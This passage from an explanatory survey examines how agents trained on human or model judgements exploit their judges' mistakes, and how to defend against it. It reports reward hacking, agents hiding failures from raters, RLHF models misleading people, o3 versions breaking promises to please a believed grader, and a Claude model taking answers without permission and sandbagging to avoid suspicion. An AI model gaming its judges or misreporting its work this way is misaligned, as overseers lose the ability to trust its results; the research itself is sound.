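*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a possible limitation but doesn't measure it. Its tower-building agent eventually outscored people, so the marks were good enough for a task in which most useful actions visibly move the agent closer to the goal. A better test would use requests that require the agent to undo something first, and compare agents trained on progress marks with agents trained on judgements of the finished task.

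As a solution, the team suggests having people judge longer interactions, but this would leave less feedback to learn from. One verdict per instruction would yield about 1.3 million judgements from the same recordings, instead of 5.1 million marks, assuming the 3.5 instructions per episode seen in live evaluation. The reward model would also have to infer which of the many actions before each verdict mattered. Researchers could collect both marks and verdicts, and give the verdicts more weight.

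Giving raters clearer instructions is an easier remedy. Entrants could read on the 2022 BASALT contest page that players were allowed to kill extra animals that had wandered into the pen, break blocks they had misplaced, and reshape the ground to make room for a house. In a short clip, all of these could look like damage. The judges' form for the house task listed examples of harm but left out the rule that allowed reshaping the ground, so a judge could have penalised a player for something the rules allowed.

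## What happens when training exploits the judges' mistakes?

If a rater clicks the wrong button one time in ten, regardless of what the agent does, the reward becomes noisier but the best behaviour still earns the most. Ibarz and colleagues tested this in Atari games by making a programmed judge give wrong answers at random. Error rates of 5% to 10%, the range they saw in their human contractors' answers, had little effect in most games, although agents in Montezuma's Revenge did much worse.

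Other mistakes depend on what the agent does, so it can learn to cause them. Suppose people ask an agent to put a ball in a box. In 99% of attempts it aims for the box and succeeds 60% of the time, and raters judge 90% of these attempts correctly. In the other 1% it drops the ball behind the box, where the video doesn't show it, and raters pass 70% of these failures. Dropping the ball behind the box therefore earns a pass more often than aiming for the box (70% against 58%), so reinforcement learning will tend to make it more common.

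| | Before training | If the agent always drops the ball behind the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that raters pass | 58% | 70% |
| Attempts that really succeed | 59% | 0% |
| Attempts that raters misjudge | 11% | 70% |

A check of the raters' accuracy before training would have raised no alarm, because they rarely saw the behaviour that fools them.

### Two places where errors enter

A coded score, such as the points in CoastRunners, can go wrong in one step, when someone writes it. A learned reward can go wrong in two. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the reward that people really want the agent to earn, R\*, the reward that human raters give, R<sub>human</sub>, and the reward used in training, R<sub>train</sub>, which usually comes from a reward model. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)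 The total error is then

$$R_{\text{train}}-R^{*}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{train}}-R_{\text{human}})}_{\text{prediction gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{human}}-R^{*})}_{\text{judgement gap}} .$$

The *prediction gap* is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' judgements, and the *judgement gap* is the raters' error in judging what the agent achieved. An agent can raise its training reward by doing the task better or by widening either gap.

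The ball behind the box is a judgement gap, because even a reward model that predicted the raters perfectly would reward it. It would be a prediction gap if raters would have marked those attempts as failures, but the reward model had never been trained on one and scored them too high.

### Predicted reward rises while the score falls

Ibarz and colleagues studied the prediction gap in nine Atari games. A program with access to the game's score chose between clips, so the judge made no mistakes. The researchers took the reward model from the most successful run in each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

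The new agent did not do significantly better than the original one in any game, even though training might sound easier with a reward model that had already finished learning. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

The comparisons used to train each reward model covered at most 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps, less than 1%. Many also showed the original agent's behaviour at different stages of its training. A new agent can learn in a different order and reach situations that no comparison covers. Rewards could also be badly timed, since the reward models were less accurate over 25 steps than over 1,000, and Ibarz and colleagues think agents could exploit this. For example, if a model rewards the moment just before a goal, an agent may collect that reward repeatedly without ever scoring.

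DeepMind gave a similar explanation in 2017 for the agents that stopped trying to score in Pong when human feedback ended early. The agents kept exploring, so the reward model had to predict rewards for situations that nobody had judged. Some predictions were too high, and the agents learned to seek out those situations. In one video, an agent hits the ball back and forth endlessly because the reward model rated this above winning or losing a point.

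A reward model can cause this problem even if its predictions are right on average. Suppose an agent is choosing among equally good behaviours, and the model's errors about them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The more behaviours the agent searches, the more the model overestimates the one with the highest predicted reward, by about 1.5 on average for 10 behaviours, 2.5 for 100 and 3.9 for 10,000.

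A rise in predicted reward, such as the Playhouse agent's, is therefore weak evidence that an agent has improved.

### A hand in front of the camera

In its 2017 account of learning from human preferences, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a grasp to the human judges from the camera's angle.

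The robot could learn this without any notion of a camera or an audience. Presumably some of its early movements happened to put the hand in front of the object, people preferred those clips, and training made such movements more common. The reward model may have predicted people's choices perfectly, and extra raters would have seen the same misleading clips.

OpenAI dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. OpenAI gives no figures for how often the robot had fooled people, so the case shows that this can happen but doesn't show how common it is.

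Judges can also reward the wrong behaviour when they see everything the agent does. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments with Pong and Breakout, human contractors cared more about whether the agent hit the ball than whether it scored. The agent could then sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors penalised deaths, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive.

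The Playhouse also has a camera problem, because raters watched recordings from the solver's viewpoint and the agent therefore controlled what they saw. The rules called for a negative mark when the agent knocked over an object, but an agent that turned away while a tower fell might have avoided one. This is a risk of the format rather than a reported failure.

### Raters who see part of what happened

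*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this kind of problem mathematically. In its main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The rater sees only a log. A failed installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can run the same command with error messages switched off.

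If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing the driver, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the failure. Suppose people value stopping at 0, a visible failure at −5, and a hidden failure at −6 because they also dislike the hiding. A rater who considers both explanations equally likely gives this log a value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−6) = −3.

| What happened | True value | Value to the rater |
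| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent stopped after the driver | 0 | −3 |
| CUDA failed and the log shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| CUDA failed and the agent hid the error | −6 | −3 |

A successful installation looks the same whether error messages are on or off, so only failures affect the choice between the two. A hidden failure is 1 point worse than a visible one but looks 2 points better to the rater. Training on the rater's choices will therefore favour switching the messages off.

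If the rater thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability p, the log's value is −6p. Hiding a failure scores better than reporting it whenever −6p is greater than −5, or p is below about 83%, so the rater has to be very suspicious to remove the incentive to hide failures.

Such suspicion can also teach the agent to make worse choices. Suppose CUDA will probably fail to install, so the best choice is to stop after the driver. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values that choice at −5.4, which is worse than an open failure. The agent then learns to attempt the CUDA installation with error messages on, just to avoid appearing to hide something.

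Lang and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways for training to go wrong in their setting. Let G(s) be the true value of a trajectory s, and let G<sub>obs</sub>(s) be the value the rater expects after seeing part of it. The overestimation and underestimation errors are

$$E^{+}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)\big),\qquad E^{-}(s)=\max\big(0,\,G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big).$$

Averaging over everything a policy π does gives

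$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+\overline{E}^{+}(\pi)-\overline{E}^{-}(\pi),$$

where J is how good the policy is and J<sub>obs</sub> is how good it looks. Training picks the policy that looks best. If that policy is worse than the truly best one but looks better, overestimation minus underestimation must be higher for it. So either raters overestimate it more, which Lang and colleagues call *deceptive inflation*, or they underestimate it less, which they call *overjustification*. Both can happen together.

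Overjustification means giving up real value to make a better impression. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but the meeting is less useful because it leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

The proof assumes that what raters see depends only on the situation, that they give unlimited comparisons, and that their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their beliefs. Real raters are less consistent, and Lang and colleagues expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

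### Did training on approval make raters worse?

Wen and colleagues tried to measure the judgement gap before and after training. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They rewarded the answers using models trained on human judgements. They had too few judgements of programs to do the same, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. In an earlier pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

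People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in outputs people accepted | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
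| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The question-answering models had become better at inventing convincing evidence, and the incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed the tests people wrote for them. People spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

For a while this looked like strong evidence that ordinary training on human feedback teaches models to mislead. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the reward model for the questions was never given the story. The answering model was given only a short extract, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to settle the answer. It couldn't learn to be right, and the reward model couldn't have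 identified a right answer, so the answering model could only learn to sound convincing.

Chandna and colleagues reran the version that used general chatbot preferences. They switched to a newer language model, gave both models the full story and made the setup more realistic in other ways. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, the model learned little. Even then, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing story can't fully explain the original result.

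The rerun covered one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. It doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the models that Wen and colleagues trained. But those models were trained under unusual conditions, so we can't use the results to estimate how much ordinary training misleads people. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is realistic, because human raters often can't check everything either. That is a fair description of many raters, but it makes the study an example of what happens when judges lack information, which is the situation that Lang and colleagues analysed.

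### Models that know they have a grader

The robot hand learned one trick because people had rewarded it. A more capable model may detect that it is being graded and infer what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader was a program that scores code, not a person.

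A model that tries to please its grader is hard to recognise because it behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents to change what each believed. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped the two preferences.

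In one test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also more closely followed the grader's supposed preferences on harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Their response to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The increase was clear in some tests and weak or uncertain in others.

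The judgement gap is harder to close when a model can predict what each training example rewards. Designers would normally respond to a known trick by adding examples in which it fails. But a model that correctly predicts what the new examples reward will do well on them, so training won't penalise it. The model may also exploit a weakness that it has only read about.

Højmark and colleagues cite other cases from 2026. The evaluation organisation METR found that early submissions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol contained code that revealed information about a task's hidden tests. Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The Claude case is more relevant to human judges because the model adjusted its work to what a person might notice.

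These models work with text and code. The Playhouse agent was a small network trained in a simulated house, so it very probably had no representation of a rater. SIMA 2 runs on Gemini, which was presumably trained on a good deal of text about graders and rewards. Researchers could find out whether that affects its behaviour in games by running a similar test on it with opposite beliefs about what its judges reward.

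### Which defence closes which gap?

| Defence | Prediction gap | Judgement gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting fresh judgements as the agent changes | Closes much of it | Leaves it open |
| Keeping the agent close to cloned behaviour | Limits exploitation | Limits exploitation |
| Giving raters more camera views or state information | Can widen it | Closes it for hidden events |
| Judging later consequences | Can widen it | Closes it for failures that show up later |

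*Fresh judgements* have the best experimental support. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When judgements continued, the score sometimes fell for a while as predicted reward rose, but the judge could mark the new behaviour as bad once it became common. The delay between judgements matters. Their human contractors gave new ones about every six hours, during which the agent took around 1.2 million steps. The main Playhouse agent had no such correction because it used a single round of judgements.

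In the same experiments, contractors kept judging Pong and Breakout throughout training, but the agents still learned from the contractors' preference for hitting the ball. Collecting new judgements doesn't correct a mistake that raters make every time, because the new judgements contain it too.

*Keeping the agent close to cloned behaviour* works differently, because it makes unusual actions unlikely whatever reward they earn. In a common version, the designer subtracts a penalty, with weight β, for departing from the cloned policy. For a single choice among behaviours b with rewards R(b), the best policy is then

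$$\pi(b)\propto \pi_{\text{clone}}(b)\,e^{R(b)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the cloned agent uses a trick in 0.1% of attempts, and the trick earns 1 more point than anything else. Training raises that share to about 0.7% with β = 0.5 and to about 96% with β = 0.1. The Playhouse agent's continued cloning doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it also tends to keep the agent close to its cloned behaviour.

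The penalty holds back real improvements as much as tricks. It would discourage a clever way of building towers that people never used in the recordings, so designers give up some progress for this protection. The penalty also doesn't protect against tricks that people use themselves.

*More camera views or state information* would have exposed the robot hand. The Playhouse simulator tracks every object, so it could show raters an overhead view or a list of everything the agent moved. The reward model would need this information too. If raters can see a ball behind the box but the reward model gets only the agent's own view, the model can only learn the raters' average verdict on attempts that look alike from that view, which creates a prediction gap.

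Raters also need time to use what they can see. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had the full text of the story but only three minutes to check an answer against it. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

Another approach is to build the rater's beliefs into the reward model. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy. This correction found it in three, though once by luck. It failed in a case where two different outcomes produced identical logs, because no number of comparisons could show which outcome people prefer. The method also requires knowing what raters believe, which differs from person to person.

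*Judging later consequences* helps when a failure is hidden now but will show up soon. If the robot had been told to lift the object onto a shelf, a rater who waited for the end would have seen an empty shelf. In the Playhouse, a rater could wait to judge "put the ball in the box" until someone had opened the box or asked for the ball. Judging longer interactions gives the reward model less feedback to learn from, which can make its predictions worse, and some failures stay hidden until after the episode ends.

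### What live success in the Playhouse can't show

In live evaluation, people judge what the trained agent does. If it had learned strange behaviour that only the reward model scored highly, people would have seen it and marked the agent as failing. The 89% success rate is therefore good evidence that the agent's gains didn't come mainly from the prediction gap.

The same success rate can't rule out a judgement gap, because people supplied both the training signal and the final verdict. A mistake that both groups make would raise the score. Live evaluation does remove some mistakes, because a person playing in the same house, unlike someone watching a recording, can walk round the box and look.

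The scripted tests provide a small check that doesn't depend on the judges. Their code reads the positions of objects, so an agent can't pass by only making a ball look as if it is next to a box. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the judgement-trained agent beat the cloned agent on all six tests. Its improvement on those tasks was therefore real, but the tests cover few of the things people asked for.

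DeepMind's team could test the judgement gap more directly by adapting the method of Wen and colleagues. Careful judges, able to replay each attempt in full from any angle, would decide which attempts by the cloned and judgement-trained agents really failed. The team would then compare the share of each agent's failures that ordinary raters had passed. With 300 real failures from each agent, a rise in that share from 10% to 20% would be easy to detect. If the better agent really fails 11% of the time, finding 300 failures would require reviewing about 2,700 attempts.

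## Can an AI model replace the human judge?

An agent in training makes far more attempts than people can watch. Judging Minecraft videos for BASALT was slow, and longer recordings take even more time. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings of computer tasks, an average of 15 minutes each.

The Playhouse reward model avoided this problem, but it needed millions of marks and was useful only for behaviour similar to what people had judged. A general AI model that can interpret video can start without any marks, and it can score an instruction nobody has judged before. *MCU* (2023) describes such a judge for Minecraft. GPT-4o writes criteria for each task, and a model then scores frames from the agent's video against them. The SIMA Team went further and trained an agent on a model's scores.

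### SIMA 2's practice loop

The loop uses Gemini three times: as the agent, as a task setter and as a judge. One round works like this:

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives the agent an instruction that it can probably carry out from there. It can change the task as the game goes on. The team can also show it the agent's recent results, so that it sets more practice in weak skills.
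2. The agent attempts the task while the system records a video.
3. The judge scores the video from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. Its rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, which means that unnecessary actions cost points.
4. The agent trains on its scored attempts, and the improved agent starts the next round.

The team used human judgement only before the loop started, to calibrate the rubric on pairs of attempts.

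Comparisons like these can't show where the pass mark should be. If people prefer the first of two attempts, a judge agrees with them whether it scores the attempts 60 and 40, 90 and 70, or 30 and 10. With a pass mark of, say, 50, one attempt would pass in the first case, both in the second and neither in the third. The team also collected pass-or-fail ratings, which could help determine the pass mark, but *SIMA 2* mentions only preference pairs when explaining how the team arrived at the rubric.

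### Who measured the improvement?

The team first tried the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that it had kept out of SIMA 2's training. At first it used a fixed list of tasks, such as "Gather the berries" and "Extinguish the campfire", instead of the task setter. The original agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds the agent did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

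The judge that had supplied the reward also produced all of these scores, including the human players'. That favours the agent, which had been trained to score well with this judge. The people presumably hadn't seen the rubric, and a player could lose points for wandering a little on the way to the berries. The team already had coded tests for ASKA, which it had used to compare SIMA 2 with the original SIMA agent. Running them before and after the practice would be an easy independent check on the judge's scores.

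For the full loop, the team told the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance. For example, the agent had struggled with ASKA's unusual crafting menu, and learned to use it after the task setter gave it more practice. Team members then gave the agent instructions themselves as it worked through the game's technology tree, the sequence of things a player must make to progress. It got much further than the original SIMA agent, or than SIMA 2 had before this practice, and built a shelter within an hour. This is the best evidence that the loop taught real skills, because the game, rather than the judge, determines whether a player can build a shelter.

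A third experiment used Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates realistic worlds an agent can move around in. The agent practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. It hadn't practised in natural scenes, but its scores also rose on most of the tasks there, such as walking to a red mushroom.

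The Gemini judge also measured these improvements. The new scenes test whether the agent has learned more than the layout of familiar ones, but they don't test the judge, which could mistake a red flower for a mushroom in any scene. Genie 3 has no list of object positions for code to check, so an independent check would probably need people.

### How can a judge agree with people and still pick a different winner?

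*WorldOlympiad 2.0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic scores with human ratings for five *world models*, systems that predict how a scene will change as a robot acts in it. Judging them is similar to judging game agents, since a person or an automatic system has to score a video, in this case of a robot handling objects. The automatic score combined ratings from a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, with computed measurements of geometry and movement. Ten people rated the same videos without knowing which system had produced them.

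| System | Average human score | Average automatic score | Human rank | Automatic rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LingBot-VA | 0.608 | 0.519 | 1 | 2 |
| GR00T | 0.595 | 0.643 | 2 | 1 |
| Long-WAM | 0.512 | 0.496 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast-WAM | 0.487 | 0.454 | 4 | 4 |
| Cosmos3 | 0.435 | 0.439 | 5 | 5 |

Two systems are one rank out and the other three match, so Spearman's rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6(1^2+1^2)}{5(5^2-1)} = 0.90 .$$

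Swapping any two neighbours in a list of five gives exactly this correlation of 0.90. A swap at the top lowers the correlation as much as one at the bottom, although someone choosing a system cares mostly about the top. There are also only five systems, which can be ordered in 120 ways. Five of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.90, so an automatic score unrelated to human opinion would do this well about 4% of the time.

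People rated the top two systems almost equally, while the automatic score put GR00T well ahead. GR00T's videos came from a simulator that carried out its actions, so the background stayed stable, which the automatic score rewarded heavily. Wang and colleagues report that people were more bothered by its pauses between bursts of action and its drift off course. The two systems controlled different robots on largely different tasks, so neither ranking proves that one is better. But people and the automatic judge scored the same videos, so those differences don't explain why their scores for GR00T disagree.

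This kind of agreement also matters less for training than for ranking. Each average covers up to 500 videos, so mistakes on single videos can cancel out, but an agent that trains on its scored attempts learns from each score separately.

### How often is a model right about a single attempt?

Most tests of model judges use agents that operate websites and desktop software. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 model judges on 1,302 expert-labelled attempts by web agents. The best judge, based on GPT-4o, had a *precision* of 69.8%, so about three in ten of the attempts it passed were actually failures. It passed 83% of the successes. The websites' own coded checks had a higher precision, 83.8%, but passed only 56% of the successes, because code can miss valid ways of doing a task. Two experts labelling the same attempts agreed 89.3% of the time, so a model can't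 be expected to match every expert verdict.

Model judges were much worse at detecting harm. When a GPT-4o mini judge reported that an agent's action had possible side effects, it was wrong more than nine times in ten. Such a judge would be of little use for checking whether an agent had broken BASALT's rule against damaging the village.

*AgentHorizon* tests newer models on failures that look like competent work. People recorded themselves carrying out two similar instructions, and the researchers paired each recording with the other instruction. One instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it exactly as requested. In another recording, which Claude Opus 4.7 judged a success, the person finishes the task but also publishes text that nobody asked for.

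The best judge, GPT-5.5, had a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the harder recordings and 92.6% on the easier ones. The researchers classed a recording as hard if three other models often misjudged it, so the judge would probably score higher than 80.9% on ordinary tasks.

As with human raters, balanced accuracy hides which kind of mistake a judge makes, and this affects its precision. If *s* and *f* are again the shares of real successes passed and real failures failed, and *p* is the agent's true success rate, then

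$$\text{precision}=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+(1-f)(1-p)} .$$

The table applies this to two judges' results on the hard recordings. GPT-5.5 could use tools to look through a recording, while Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, received everything at once.

| | GPT-5.5 | Qwen 3.6 27B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real successes passed | 71.8% | 93.8% |
| Real failures failed | 90.0% | 61.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.9% | 77.6% |
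| Precision if the agent succeeds 10% of the time | 44% | 21% |
| Precision if it succeeds 25% of the time | 71% | 45% |
| Precision if it succeeds 50% of the time | 88% | 71% |

An agent in an unfamiliar game starts with a low success rate, as SIMA 2 did in ASKA. If it copied every attempt that a judge like Qwen passed, more than half of its examples would be failures. Reinforcement learning handles these errors better because a success is still more than twice as likely to pass as a failure. That advantage disappears if the judge's wrong passes are concentrated on one kind of behaviour, because the agent can learn to repeat it.

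Many of a model judge's mistakes happen because the evidence is tiny or off the screen. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones on 120 attempts at desktop tasks. A model judge agreed with the people on 95 attempts, and code that could read the software's internal state agreed on 113. The model could miss an agent typing two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two, or text that had scrolled out of view. In a game, the contents of a closed inventory are similarly out of view.

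Giving a model tools to search the recording doesn't always help. With them, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy on *AgentHorizon*'s hard recordings rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%.

A judge can also wrongly accept the agent's own claim of success. *OSReward* (2026) argues that a judge has to decide whether the agent reached the goal, not whether it said so. SIMA 2 reports its successes in messages such as "I found a campfire", so it would be sensible to keep these out of the judge's input.

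The worst agreement comes from *ManimAgent* (2026), which is about an agent that makes educational animations. On 37 videos, a model's pass-or-fail verdicts matched blind human ratings only 49% of the time, and its scores were slightly lower for videos that people rated higher. The researchers based their conclusions about quality on the human ratings and used the model only to guide repairs. The sample is small and animations aren't game recordings, but the result is a good reason to test a judge again on each new kind of video. *SIMA 2* doesn't report whether its calibration pairs included any from ASKA or Genie 3.

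### Having the model write reward code

A model can write a reward function in code and check what an agent learns from it, instead of scoring every attempt. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) presents RDA, a system that does this with GPT-5. RDA splits an instruction into subtasks and writes four or eight candidate reward functions. It trains a separate policy on each one, looks at images from three attempts per policy, scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains what went wrong. It then revises the best reward function and repeats the process, for five rounds in total.

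In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package, stay in contact with it and push it to a target. The humanoid learned to lean on the package with its torso. This moved the package towards the target, but GPT-5 noticed that the hands were barely touching it. It changed the reward for pushing to

$$r_{\text{push}}=\left(1-e^{-\max(v,0)}\right)\min(c_L,c_R),$$

where v is the package's speed towards the target, and c<sub>L</sub> and c<sub>R</sub> measure from 0 to 1 how well the left and right hands are placed. At a speed of 0.4, the first factor is 0.33. If one hand scores 0.8 and the other 0.1, the reward is only 0.03, but it rises to 0.26 if both score 0.8. The humanoid can no longer earn much by leaning.

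Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka, an earlier method in which a model also revises reward code, but using only numbers, not the behaviour. Across four humanoid tasks, RDA scored 0.70 for following the instruction as intended and Eureka scored 0.47. RDA completed the tasks 42% of the time, slightly less often than Eureka, whose humanoid sometimes threw a package to the target.

GPT-4.1, not people, scored how well instructions were followed. The team chose a model other than GPT-5 to reduce bias, but two OpenAI models may still miss some of the same mistakes. Better evidence comes from a test on two tasks, pushing a package and plugging in a charger, where the benchmarks' own code measured success. When the team added GPT-5's analysis of the recordings to a version of Eureka, the success rate rose from 55% to 83%.

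RDA also needs far fewer verdicts than SIMA 2's loop. With eight candidates, three attempts each and five rounds, GPT-5 looks at 120 attempts per task. A person could watch that many short videos in a few hours, so people could check the model's verdicts or make their own. The finished reward is also code that an engineer can read.

But the code needs information such as hand positions, which commercial games usually don't provide and Genie 3 doesn't have. A full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours on a graphics processor. The rewards can also conflict, as in a basketball task where the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it.

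### Does a model judge extend human standards or freeze them?

The main arguments for model judges are cost and coverage. A few human comparisons can shape a rubric that the model then applies to any number of videos. The rubric stays the same as the agent improves, whereas human raters tend to expect more from a better agent. If the designers find a fault in the rubric, they can correct it and rescore every stored video, which would be very expensive with human raters. *BEDD* supports a limited use of model judges, in which automatic evaluation gives researchers quick feedback during development and people still do the final evaluation.

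A small set of comparisons captures only what certain people preferred in certain situations. A rubric that penalizes unnecessary actions suits a player who wants berries quickly. A player who wants a companion to explore with might prefer an agent that stops to look around, but the agent would keep learning to hurry unless someone changed the rubric.

Choosing a rubric on a small sample can also make the judge look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 wordings of the rubric on the same 100 pairs, and each would agree with people 75% of the time in the long run. If their errors are independent, the best will appear to agree about 83% of the time by luck. The effect would be smaller in practice because real wordings tend to fail on the same pairs, but the team would still need new pairs to measure the true rate. *SIMA 2* gives neither the number of pairs nor the final rate of agreement.

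The model also makes errors of its own. In SIMA 2's loop, the agent, the task setter and the judge are all versions of Gemini, so they may misunderstand the same things. If Gemini mistook a water barrel for a rain collector, the task setter could ask for the rain collector, the agent could walk to the barrel and the judge could pass the attempt. A judge model from another company would help with mistakes that only Gemini makes.

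A single score can also be hard to interpret. A 55 might mean that the agent took a long detour and then finished the task, or that it took a direct route but didn't quite finish. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends reporting separate scores for the process and the outcome. In a game, that would let designers reward completion first and decide later how much they care about detours.

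The evidence so far suggests that a model judge is good enough to help an agent learn, as in the ASKA shelter example. But it is a poor choice as the only measure of whether the agent has learned, especially if the agent was trained on that judge's scores.

### How much human rating would reveal drift?

A judge that agreed with people at the start can become less reliable as the agent's behaviour changes. To detect this, people can rate a random sample of the attempts the judge passed in each round. If they used to accept 90% of these and now accept 80%, the judge is passing more failures. The table shows how many videos people would need to rate in each of the two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The hours assume five raters per video and 70 seconds per rating, roughly the time short Playhouse recordings took.

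| Fall in the share of passes that people accept | Videos per round | Hours of rating per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 90% to 70% | about 60 | 6 |
| From 90% to 80% | about 200 | 19 |
| From 90% to 85% | about 690 | 67 |

So detecting a large fall takes little rating time. Rating the 200 videos would take 19 hours, about 7% of the time that BASALT's judging took in 2022. For longer tasks, at 15 minutes per recording, a single rater would need 50 hours for 200.

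A new trick may be too rare at first to change the overall figure. If it makes up 2% of the passed attempts, a random sample of about 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. The raters would still have to recognise the trick, and extra camera views would make it easier to spot. They should also rate some of the attempts that the judge failed, because a judge that starts rejecting good work can teach the agent to avoid doing such work.

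The value of checking a model judge against people also depends on what the human raters are asked. In *Planner Matters! An Efficient and Unbalanced Multi-agent Collaboration Framework for Long-horizon Planning* (2026), three people scored a random sample using the same rubric as the model judge. This tests whether the model applies the rubric as people would. To test whether the rubric still matches what people want, researchers should show raters only the instruction and the video, and ask whether they would be satisfied with the result.

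The human raters' standards may change between rounds, which could look like drift in the AI judge. Mixing some unmarked first-round videos into each new batch would show whether the raters' standards had changed.
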